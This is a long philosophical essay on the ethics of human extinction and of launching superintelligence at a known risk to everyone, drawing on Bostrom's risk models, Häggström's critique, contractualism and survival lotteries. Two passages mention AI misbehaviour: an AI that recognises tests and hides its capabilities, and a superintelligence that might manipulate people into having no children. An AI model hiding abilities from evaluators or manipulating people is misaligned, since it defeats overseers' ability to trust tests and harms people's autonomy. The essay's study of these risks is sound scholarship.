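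Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people alive at the time, and cause them psychological trauma. She judges these by contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Their reasons for rejecting it must be personal, such as the burden it would place on them. Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two objections. People who never exist cannot reject anything, and the end of civilisation does not in itself harm anyone in particular. Someone who loves music may be distressed to think that nobody will play it again, but her distress counts as part of the trauma.

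On this account, Smart's ruler does wrong because he kills people, though he causes them no trauma, since they never learn what is coming. The childless world is different, because Finneron-Burns holds that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the people alive at the time.

The word "involuntary" matters because dying out slowly would probably be hard on the people who lived through it. Samuel Scheffler argues that if people knew humanity was about to end, many would lose interest in much of what now gives their lives value. The last generation would also grow old with nobody younger to produce food or care for them. David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, but because of these hardships he allows that a few more births might be justifiable to make the end more gradual. Adults who understood all this could still accept extinction.

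But the agreement could not be unanimous at first, because babies cannot agree to anything. They would also be the ones left in the emptiest world. They could confirm or reject the plan only when they grew up, after about eighteen years without births, but they would still be young enough to have children if they disagreed. The plan therefore leaves time for people to change their minds, unlike the ruler's weapon.

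In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick simply assume that nonexistence cannot harm merely possible people, and that such people therefore have no claim to be created. They argue that nothing in contractualism itself rules out such claims. They draw on Derek Parfit's suggestion that creating someone can be good for her even though she would not have been worse off if she had never existed.

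It is still hard to see who has the claim if nobody creates the person. If merely possible people do have claims, a couple who stop at two children owe a justification to a great many of them. Beard and Kaczmarek could say that the couple's own reasons outweigh those claims, but everyone in the childless world may have reasons as good as the couple's.

### Three views of an empty world

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and classifies views of extinction by what they imply about each. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. On equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, the state is bad as well, because humanity loses the happiness, art, science and friendship it would otherwise have had. On pro-extinctionist views,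 a world without people would be better than one with them.

Torres illustrates the difference between equivalence and further-loss views with two imaginary worlds, one with eleven billion people and one with ten billion. A catastrophe kills ten billion in each. An equivalence theorist thinks the two catastrophes are equally bad. A further-loss theorist thinks the second is far worse, because it leaves nobody to continue the human species.

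| Position | Secret, painless killing | Childlessness by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, if a painless death harms the person who dies | Not bad, if nobody suffers from it |
| Further-loss | Very bad, on many versions mainly because of the lost future | Very bad, though perhaps less so |
| Pro-extinctionist | Usually wrong, though the empty world would be an improvement | Good |

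Most pro-extinctionists would oppose Smart's ruler. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children but rejects any method that shortens lives. A few radicals call for mass killing, including the Gaia Liberation Front, which regards humanity as a cancer on the biosphere.

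The ruler is an awkward case for an equivalence theorist who agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies. If the killing is painless and instantaneous, then on this view it harms nobody. The theorist can still object that the ruler had no right to decide, but that objection concerns consent rather than how bad extinction is.

Further-loss theorists have more trouble with the childless world. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Yet everyone who could complain of this crime would have taken part in it. Further-loss theorists can reply that an outcome may be terrible without wronging anybody. To prevent it, they could try to change people's minds, but if everyone still refused, they could continue humanity only by forcing some people to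 bear children. The value of the future doesn't give them that right, just as it didn't give successionists the right to kill people who stood in their way.

Torres also imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone not to have children. Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably not object if it used good arguments and coerced no one. But people would find it very hard to know whether a mind so much cleverer than theirs had convinced them or manipulated them.

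### Creating people without asking them

Nobody can ask a person who doesn't exist whether she would like to exist. In a footnote, Smart mentions a feeling that conscious experience is so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of the chance to "drink the daylight", but he finds the metaphysics of this feeling odd. If a couple have no child, nobody has missed out on conscious experience, but a child they do have can complain that she did not consent to being born.

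The philosopher Seana Shiffrin developed a version of that complaint in 1999. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a course handout, covers her argument and several objections to it. Shiffrin thinks of harms as conditions, such as pain and death, that put a person's circumstances badly at odds with her will, and she denies that harm and benefit are opposite ends of one scale. A rescuer may break a drowning man's arm while pulling him out, because this prevents a greater harm. But he generally may not break someone's arm without asking to give him a pure benefit, one that doesn't save him from any harm.

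In her main example, a man called Wealthy gives away gold bricks by dropping them from a balloon, and one of them breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Shiffrin thinks that Unlucky may claim damages even though he keeps the gold. She thinks having a child is similar. Parents expose the child, without her consent, to all the burdens of a life, and they don't save her from anything by conceiving her, since nobody suffers from not being conceived. Shiffrin concludes that all parents are answerable for the burdens they impose, and thinks this helps explain why the law makes them pay child support. She doesn't conclude that people should stop having children.

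One objection is that the example seems wrong largely because dropping bricks on people is dangerous, and that would be wrong even if nobody got hurt. Another appeals to hypothetical consent. The drowning man would surely have agreed to a broken arm, while Unlucky might not have agreed to his. Since most people are glad to be alive, a defender of parents can say that a child is more like the drowning man. Shiffrin replies that even if both men were equally likely to agree, it would be harder to justify injuring someone only to benefit him than to save him. She adds that people differ so much in the benefits they value that it is risky to guess what someone else would accept.

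The parents might also say that they could not have done better by this child. As McMahan notes in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, a child conceived at another time would have come from different gametes and been a different child. But Shiffrin can accept this, because on her account an act can harm someone without leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout also raises a simpler objection, that we may be more confident that Shiffrin's conclusion is false than that her premises are true.

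If the lack of prior consent were enough to make creating people wrong, every birth would be wrong, and everyone ought to remain childless. It seems more reasonable to say that consent is not required when nobody yet exists to give or refuse it. Instead, parents take on a duty to look after the child once she exists, which is close to Shiffrin's own conclusion. People who choose not to have children have no such duty, and they wrong no one by not taking it on.

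### Separating consent from killing

The ruler kills his subjects and also ignores their wishes. To see how much ignoring their wishes matters by itself, suppose he instead puts a drug in the water that makes everyone infertile and has no other effect. Nobody dies early, and humanity dies out just as slowly as in the childless world. People who wanted children have lost something enormously important to them, and they can fairly say that the decision was not his to make.

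Now suppose that nobody was going to have children anyway and nobody ever finds out about the drug, so everyone lives exactly as they would have without it. The ruler could truthfully say that they would all have chosen the same, but he has still taken a decision that belonged to them, much like the neighbour who repaints a house while its owner is away. So he needed their actual consent even though the drug made no difference to their lives. Using the drug is still a far smaller wrong than using the weapon, which suggests that most of what is wrong with the weapon is that it kills people who want to live.

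Suppose instead that every adult asks the ruler to use the weapon. It would still be wrong for him to use it, because the children have not asked to die. If there were no children and everyone had made a settled, informed request, it would be hard to name anyone he wronged. But someone who agrees with Locke that nobody can validly consent to an immoral arrangement might deny that the requests gave the ruler permission, and a further-loss theorist would still think the result a catastrophe. Unanimous consent answers the complaint that he decided for people without asking them, but it does not settle whether the decision was good.

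### When one person refuses

In a third version, everyone except one woman, who wants humanity to continue, agrees to have no more children. Nobody may kill or sterilise her to complete the plan. But her refusal does not oblige anyone else to have a child. If it did, other people would have to go through pregnancy and parenthood against their will because of her wishes.

She also has her own interests at stake, because she will grow old in an emptying world she did not choose. She can object on that ground under Finneron-Burns's account. Her objection doesn't seem strong enough to justify forcing anyone to have children, but it may give her a claim to other help. For instance, the others could leave her machines and stores of food, and a willing donor could help her have a child.

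She could not save humanity by having children. Estimates of the smallest self-sustaining population range from about 150 people to 40,000. Any child she had would probably end up alone, and would have a much stronger version of Shiffrin's complaint than most children do.

Her refusal has far more effect if the others want the ruler to use his weapon. They can decide about their own lives, but he cannot use the weapon without killing her too, so he may not use it at all, however large the majority in favour. A successor AI that was certain to kill everyone would be like the weapon, since its builders could not exempt the people who refused. It is less clear that one person could veto an act with only a small chance of killing her, because people impose small risks of death on one another every day, for example by driving.

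## Launching superintelligence at a known risk to everyone

A company that launches a superintelligence may hope to cure the same people it endangers, which gives it a much better case than Smart's ruler had. But it would expose everyone to the same danger at once, and that danger could be far greater than any that motorists impose on one another. Bostrom asks how much risk would be worth accepting for longer lives. His simplest models treat the risk as a known number, though nobody knows what it is.

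### The go/no-go model

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth and the median age of the world's population. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Where x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

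(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

The limit is so high because a small chance of a very long life still produces a large average. At a risk of 95 per cent, life expectancy after the decision to launch is 5 per cent of 1,400 years, or 70 years. That is more than the 40 years expected without a launch, even though in nineteen cases out of twenty everyone would die that day.

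Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The result depends heavily on it all the same. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the comparison would be between 60 years and 40, and the limit would fall to one third. His general formula also allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub>m<sub>0</sub>),

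where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, a 20-year gain would justify a risk of up to two thirds.

Many people also care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate and takes 3 per cent a year as a medium value. In the go/no-go choice, that rate shrinks the 40 years to the equivalent of about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, so the highest acceptable risk drops from 97 to 44 per cent.

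Risk aversion lowers the limit again. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom models this with the utility function u(x) = x<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ), where x is now the amount of life a person gets. Each further year adds less utility than the one before. With γ = 0.26, a typical value in health economics, the limit is 93 per cent without discounting and 35 per cent with it. Nobody knows whether a value estimated from choices about ordinary lifespans would hold for a life of 1,400 years.

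### Waiting for AI to become safer

Nobody has to choose between now and never. If researchers can make AI safer, it may pay to wait, although some people will die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p<sub>0</sub> and shrinks by a constant fraction each year, so that after t years it is p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>. Without discounting, the launch date that maximises life expectancy is then

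t* = (1/r) ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)],

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. At that date, the benefit of a little more safety exactly balances the chance of dying before the launch. The table gives the results of his formulas for an initial risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly cut in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay with 3 per cent discounting |
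|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 50 per cent | 29 years |
| 5 per cent | 8.8 years | 32 per cent | 15.3 years |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 19 per cent | 11.3 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 3 per cent | 3.9 years |
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years | 1 per cent | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting gains little, and very fast progress does too because the work is soon done. Discounting makes waiting more attractive, because the centuries at stake count for less. In the 10 per cent row, if life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Adding medium risk aversion raises the delay to a little over 8 years.

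The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent. The rates differ because most people now alive will die several decades from now, not at a constant rate from today. Using 0.8 per cent in the formula raises the undiscounted delay in the 10 per cent row from 9.4 years to almost 20. The longer delay is an overestimate, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it suggests that his delays are too short.

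Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety improves at an uneven rate. Researchers can study a finished system directly, so he assumes that safety improves very rapidly for weeks or months once the system exists, then fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. He sums up the best strategy in many of his scenarios as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means finishing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it.

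In another version the decision-maker does not know the risk but can run tests, and the probability that a system fails a test equals its actual risk. Repeated passes bring the launch forward, and repeated failures delay it. This assumes that the test results are reliable, but Häggström points out that an AI able to recognise a test may hide what it can do, so its developers can trust the results only if they already know that it is not deceiving them.

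### What the models leave out

Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves the impersonal view for later work. This matters because his 2003 paper showed that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also leaves out digital minds with moral status. The people who take the risk are supposed to be the ones who benefit, so his case for launching is not successionist.

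He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He also observes that nobody can simply set the date, and that a badly run pause could make matters worse, for instance by moving the work into secret military programmes or by becoming a permanent ban.

Medical progress might also make waiting less deadly. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with a smaller risk of dying than they would face today by waiting ten. Anyone concerned about deaths from delay therefore also has a reason to fund research on ageing, which doesn't put everyone else at risk.

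### People who cannot wait

An average of 40 years hides large differences between people. Suppose that success adds 20 years to each life and failure, which has probability x, kills everyone. Someone with R years left gains on average if (1 − x)(R + 20) is greater than R, so the highest risk worth taking is 20/(R + 20).

| Years left without a launch | Highest acceptable risk | Years left, on average, if the risk is 50 per cent |
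|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 per cent | 12.5 |
| 20 | 50 per cent | 20 |
| 40 | 33 per cent | 30 |
| 60 | 25 per cent | 40 |

If a superintelligence launch is as likely to succeed as to fail, it more than doubles the life expectancy of a person with 5 years left but takes 20 years from that of a person with 60 years left. Any launch exposes both people to the same risk, and the first person cannot compensate the second if the launch goes wrong.

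If the gain is 1,400 years, people with different life expectancies would agree to launch but could still disagree about when. Even someone with 60 years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below about 96 per cent. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. By the undiscounted formula, a person with 5 years left should want a launch today, while a person with 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. By then, on the model's assumption of a constant death rate, the person with 5 years left would have only an 8 per cent chance of being alive.

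Bostrom argues on prioritarian grounds that the worse off deserve extra weight in deciding when to launch superintelligence. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain, and the old and sick cannot wait for the risk to fall. Giving these groups priority therefore makes the best launch date earlier.

Much depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom argues against counting the young as worse off merely because they have lived fewer years so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

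He also discusses the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. This view would favour a considerably later launch, because the old would have little left to gain and the young would have a normal lifespan to lose. Bostrom suspects people find it attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people value the time they have left. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

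His reply to the full-cup view seems right, but the prioritarian argument has another weakness. He identifies the worse off by how people would fare if nobody launched. If a launch failed, the worst off would be the small children it killed, because they would have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who judges by how people actually fare has to give their loss the most weight. Being badly off also does not usually entitle anyone to endanger other people. For example, a dying man's right to take an untested drug does not entitle him to put it in the water supply.

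People also care about their relatives. An old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man might want an earlier one to save his parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. They may, but he assumes that the young and old care about each other equally. I expect many grandparents would refuse a gamble with a grandchild's life that they would accept with their own.

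### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas people who forgo superintelligence will still die of something. He is right that doing nothing isn't safe. He instead compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease who has only months to live without the operation.

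But a surgeon needs the patient's consent. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would probably save him, even for foolish reasons. Doctors may operate without consent on unconscious accident victims because they cannot ask them, and Shiffrin's rescuer is in the same position with the drowning man. That exception doesn't cover an AI company, which can ask at least the adults it would put at risk.

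The company would also be performing one operation on everybody. Some of its patients have months to live, as in Bostrom's example, but others are healthy children with seven or eight decades ahead of them. A hospital can operate on the dying patients and send the healthy children home. A surgeon can also quote the death rate from earlier operations, and her colleagues can learn from a patient's death. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so the company would have no such rate to quote, and if the launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

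Launching superintelligence differs from roulette because it could benefit the people it endangers, and from surgery because they have not all consented. A closer comparison might be a doctor who wants to release an experimental cure into the air, knowing that it will either heal the whole town or kill everyone in it. Her patients' need gives her a reason to seek the town's agreement, but does not justify going ahead without it.

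### Counting years instead of asking people

Häggström objects that the calculation substitutes life-years for what people want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. This is a guess rather than a survey result. Still, people plainly want things besides a long life, such as a future for humanity after their own deaths, and the models leave those wishes out.

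A defender of the models could answer that people are confused, and that on reflection they would agree with the calculation. Häggström calls this paternalism, which means overriding people's wishes for their own good. He opposes giving people a chance of radical life extension at a 95 per cent risk of killing them all, though he does not oppose all paternalism. A seat-belt law also overrides people's wishes, but it is a minor inconvenience and very rarely causes a death.

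A paternalistic justification would not even apply to everyone in the worked example. At even odds and a gain of 20 years, the person with 60 years left can expect to lose from the launch. Forcing the risk on her would not be for her own good, so someone would have to justify sacrificing her prospects to improve another person's.

Häggström's most serious complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström would settle for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also thinks limiting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom disown its conclusions whenever anyone finds them reckless.

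The charge of elitism goes further than the paper warrants. Estimating the odds of an operation does not commit anyone to performing it on an unwilling patient, and whoever decides about superintelligence, by whatever procedure, would decide better with such estimates. Bostrom also acknowledges that people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow self-interest because they care about future generations or misjudge what is good for them. But he writes more boldly in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which an executive in a hurry could easily take as permission to launch.

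### Whether waiting needs consent

Defenders of an early launch can argue that a ban also raises the question of consent. If a successful launch would have saved the people who die waiting, a government that forbids it has made a decision about their lives.

Delaying the launch of superintelligence can save lives on balance, even if success would end all death at once. About 62 million people die each year, while each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. A year's delay would therefore have to cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it loses.

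If both launching and waiting required everyone's consent, neither would be permissible. Since one of them has to happen, one must be the default that can go ahead without it. A good reason to choose waiting is that it leaves people facing dangers they already face, while launching adds a new one that the company created. Similarly, people who fail to invent a cure don't need permission from everyone who has the disease.

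A ban on superintelligence is harder to defend than a failure to invent it, because a ban stops someone who is trying to help. Holding back a rescuer while a man drowns is normally terrible. It may be right if the rescue would endanger everyone else on the beach, but those who hold the rescuer back then owe the drowning man an explanation and any safer help they can give. A government that delays superintelligence likewise owes something to the people who will die waiting, including an honest effort to make the delay no longer than safety requires.

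A small group can impose a delay on everyone else, just as it can impose a launch of superintelligence. Bostrom worries that the people with power over the launch may never be very old or very sick, so waiting a few decades would suit them. By then, others will have replaced them and will have their own reasons to delay again.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in order to continue developing AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2 per cent because humanity faces many other dangers and AI might save it from them. Häggström declines to give his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits.

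Suppose a company accepts a 2 per cent risk of extinction for each new model. Häggström warns that the same allowance could then apply to other releases, and the risks would add up. If each release independently carries a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98<sup>n</sup>. For 35 releases this is about 0.49, so extinction is more likely than survival. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each would have to carry a risk of no more than about 0.06 per cent, or one in 1,700.

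This objection applies to using the parameter for each release separately. It doesn't apply to Aaronson's own use, because his 2 per cent was for AI development as a whole. The sum also assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depend on one unknown, such as whether current safety methods work, surviving ten releases is some evidence that the eleventh is safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. The evidence is weaker if the eleventh model is much more capable than the others.

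Accumulated risk is another problem for the surgery comparison. Bostrom models a single launch, though he acknowledges that superintelligence may instead arrive through many gradual advances. A patient who survives a successful operation can go home, but repeatedly releasing more powerful models is more like playing roulette, because each release exposes everyone to danger again.

The name is also imperfect because Faust pledged only his own soul, whereas a person who accepts a 2 per cent risk on behalf of humanity exposes everyone to it. If that person's neighbour would accept a risk of at most one in a million, a single policy can respect both limits only by keeping the risk at or below one in a million.

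### Developers' own estimates

The heads of AI companies have known about the danger for years. Häggström notes that in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. In May of that year, both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI.

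Researchers have given more recent figures, some much higher. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks the chance of extinction within the next decade is above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 per cent, without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

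These are the opinions of individuals who may not be typical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries would gain from a moratorium, gives a median forecast of about a 5 per cent chance of extinction. It also reports that 38 to 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

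The estimates cover different periods and events, so none of them can simply be used as x in Bostrom's inequality. But they differ enough to change whose interests a launch would serve. With a gain of 20 years, a 10 per cent risk would be worth taking for practically everyone. At 25 per cent, people with more than 60 years left to live would lose. At 50 per cent, anyone with more than 20 years left would lose, and at 70 per cent only people with less than about nine years left would gain. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers carries a risk of about 17 per cent, within the range Amodei gave.

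## Saving a few people at the cost of the rest

In Bostrom's models of a superintelligence launch, everyone lives or everyone dies. But in footnote 21 of his paper, he notes that the probability of doom could also stand for "the expected fraction of the human population that dies". On that reading, his inequality also covers plans that are certain to kill most people and save the rest.

### The 3 per cent deal

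A commenter on the forum version of the paper pointed out that, at the 97 per cent limit, the model does not distinguish between a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. If a random draw picks the survivors, each person has the same 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years under either plan. That is an average of 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch.

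| | Shared gamble | 3 per cent deal |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of a long life | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Average years per person | 42 | 42 |
| Expected deaths among eight billion people | 7.76 billion | 7.76 billion |
| Number of survivors | Everyone or nobody | 240 million |
| Chance that nobody survives | 97 per cent | None |

The commenter thinks almost everyone would find the 3 per cent deal horrible, but argues that the shared gamble is no better. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the 3 per cent deal, because its survivors could have descendants. If splitting up families seems cruel, the draw could pick whole groups of relatives and friends.

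The argument does not depend on the 97 per cent figure. For one rate of safety progress, the best time to launch in Bostrom's timing model is while the risk is still 32 per cent, which gives each person an average of 774 years of life. The matching deal would kill nearly a third of humanity for certain. Adding risk aversion gives no reason to prefer either plan, because each person's prospects are the same in both.

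Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if every measured outcome were the same. A random draw also gives people equal chances but extremely unequal results, and some egalitarians care about equal results as well as equal chances.

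The point about killing is plausible if executioners have to find the losers. But suppose the superintelligence instead releases an airborne treatment that stops ageing in 3 per cent of people and kills the rest, and nobody can tell in advance who will live. The deaths are now a side effect, as they would be in a failed launch. Few people would find this acceptable, so something besides the executions must be wrong with the deal.

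The commenter admitted neglecting unequal results. Inequality gives an egalitarian a reason to prefer the shared gamble. This reason is odd, because the gamble achieves equality mainly by making it likely that everyone dies. A better reason is that if the gamble succeeds, people keep everyone they know, while a survivor of the 3 per cent deal spends 1,400 years in a world that has lost 97 of every 100 people. Counting life-years treats these two lives as equally good.

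The commenter also infers too quickly that an act is wrong because its outcome is bad. An earthquake that kills thousands is worse than a single murder, but only the murder is wrong. The shared gamble might likewise have worse prospects than the 3 per cent deal and still be less wrong to take. This distinction offers limited comfort to the people who build a superintelligence, because launching it, unlike an earthquake, is something they do.

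### Lotteries for lives

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagined a scheme that kills some people at random to save others. Two patients, Y and Z, will die without new organs, and they want doctors to kill a healthy person whose organs could save them both. One objection is that doctors would have tremendous power if they could pick victims from people passing the hospital. Y and Z therefore propose giving everyone a number and having a computer pick a donor at random whenever natural deaths have not supplied the organs patients need.

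In *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, Singer observes that one donor might save four or five people, so at first glance it would be imprudent not to join the lottery. Suppose four people in a town of 1,000 die each year for lack of organs, and one donor could save all four. The lottery would cut each person's yearly risk of dying, whether for lack of an organ or as the donor, from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

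The 3 per cent deal is a much worse bargain. It adds two years to the average life by cutting everyone's chance of surviving the day to 3 per cent. Wanting to live longer could lead someone to join Harris's lottery and to refuse the 3 per cent deal.

Most people would reject Harris's lottery too. *Harris's Modest Proposal*, a reply from 1979, describes the random draw as a "fair and impartial way" of selecting the donor. The draw is fair, but a fair method of choosing a victim matters only if somebody is entitled to take one. A burglar who chooses a house by rolling dice treats all the householders equally, but he still has no right to rob any of them.

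John Taurek's "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) is about rescue, not killing. Suppose you can save either two strangers, A and B, or a third, C. Bradley explains in *Saving People and Flipping Coins* that Taurek would flip a coin, so that each of them has a 50 per cent chance of survival. Bradley thinks Taurek was relying on a principle of "Equal Greatest Chance", under which each person should get the highest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. Sanders applies the coin toss to a choice between saving one person and saving ten billion. Philosophers still disagree about whether Taurek thought the coin toss was required or only permitted.

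In Taurek's cases somebody will die whatever the rescuer does, but nobody has to die today if the deciders refuse both plans. Refusing gives everyone an equal and nearly certain chance of surviving the day, so the principle seems to forbid both plans. Without a superintelligence, however, hardly anyone now alive will still be living in 120 years, and either plan gives everyone an almost 3 per cent chance of living that long. If old age counts as a danger the deciders could rescue people from, the same principle favours going ahead.

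Taurek denied that lives add up, so he would also reject the argument that the 3 per cent deal is better than the gamble because 240 million survivors are better than none. He could still prefer the deal for another reason, such as the art and knowledge its survivors would preserve.

### Judging before or after the draw

Contractualists also refuse to add up different people's losses. They disagree about whether someone's complaint depends on her prospects beforehand or on what finally happens to her. Johann Frick defends the first view, called ex ante contractualism. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it as the view that people should follow principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where the strength of a claim depends on what a policy can be expected to do for that person. If we measure this in years, nobody has a claim against either plan, because everyone can expect 42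 years instead of 40 under both.

Frick limits the view with his decomposition test, which requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time it is taken. Harris's lottery fails because once the computer has picked a donor, killing him doesn't benefit him. The 3 per cent deal fails for the same reason if people are chosen by a draw and then executed. The airborne treatment passes because it selects and kills its victims in a single step, and the shared gamble also passes.

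Frick can therefore condemn the executions while permitting a treatment that kills just as many people for the same benefit. Anyone who finds both horrible has a reason to doubt the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* similarly concludes that the view's implications are very hard for contractualists to accept and that they should adopt an ex post view instead.

An ex post contractualist looks at how people actually fare. Someone who dies in the 3 per cent deal loses 40 years on average. If the deciders refuse the deal, someone who would have survived it misses out on 1,360 years. Counted in years, that person's complaint is 34 times as strong, so even the ex post view would favour the deal. To avoid this conclusion, contractualists have to say that the strength of a complaint depends on more than the number of years at stake. The person who misses out still gets to live an ordinary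 life, which the person who dies does not. This reply is surely right, and it fits Scanlon's point that some interests are more urgent than others.

The usual objection to the ex post view is that it forbids too much. Driving, for example, is almost certain to kill somebody, and the victim's complaint seems stronger than the complaint of anyone who would have to walk if driving were banned. *The Luckless and the Doomed* nevertheless defends the view as tenable and considers how its supporters can best respond.

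For AI, the ex post view may forbid too little. In one version, a complaint counts in proportion to the probability that anyone will have it. Compare a drug that is certain to kill one in a hundred of the people who take it with an AI launch that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody. If all eight billion people took the drug, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million in both cases. But somebody will certainly die from the drug, so that complaint counts in full, while the complaint against the launch counts for only a hundredth as much. Contractualists do not add up deaths, so it makes no difference that a failed launch would kill eight billion people. A theory that makes the launch so much easier to justify than the drug is mistaken.

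Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Everyone would then have some complaint about a dangerous launch, even a successful one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk, rather than the risk suggested by the available evidence. This could matter a great deal for AI, where much of the uncertainty may be ignorance about a machine that already exists. If the machine's design makes disaster practically certain, a 1 per cent estimate reflects only what the builders know, and everyone has a complaint at nearly full strength. But the builders cannot tell whether they are in this situation, so the principle gives them little help in deciding whether to launch.

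### When the deciders reserve places

So far, everyone has had the same chance of a place among the preserved. Suppose instead that ten deciders keep ten of the 240 million places for themselves and draw lots for the rest. This is plainly unfair, even though it lowers everyone else's chance by only about one in a billion. The deciders have no better claim to live than anyone else, and they have used their power over the plan to exempt themselves from the draw.

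The exemption also changes which plans the deciders have reason to accept. A decider who enters the draw like everyone else has a reason to refuse any plan that kills more than 97 per cent of people. If his place is guaranteed, he gains 1,360 years however many others die, so self-interest gives him no reason to refuse. His willingness to launch is therefore no evidence that the launch is a good bet for anyone else.

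The deciders may answer that the survivors will need them. An officer may keep a seat in a lifeboat if nobody else can steer it. But this justifies saving only as many deciders as the survivors need, and it does not justify saving the deciders' families or investors. The deciders are also poor judges of whether they are indispensable.

Including the deciders in the draw would remove the favouritism and restore their reason to be careful. But it would not answer the objection that they had no right to hold a draw in which most people would die.

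The losers' consent might answer that objection, but it is hard to say when they could give it. Everyone can still hope to win before the draw, but a loser who then wants to live no longer consents, and her earlier promise seems a very weak reason to kill her. If losers may change their minds, most of them will, and the deal will collapse. The airborne treatment avoids this problem because nobody has time to back out. If every competent adult freely asked for it, none of them could complain that they had no say, but their children still could.

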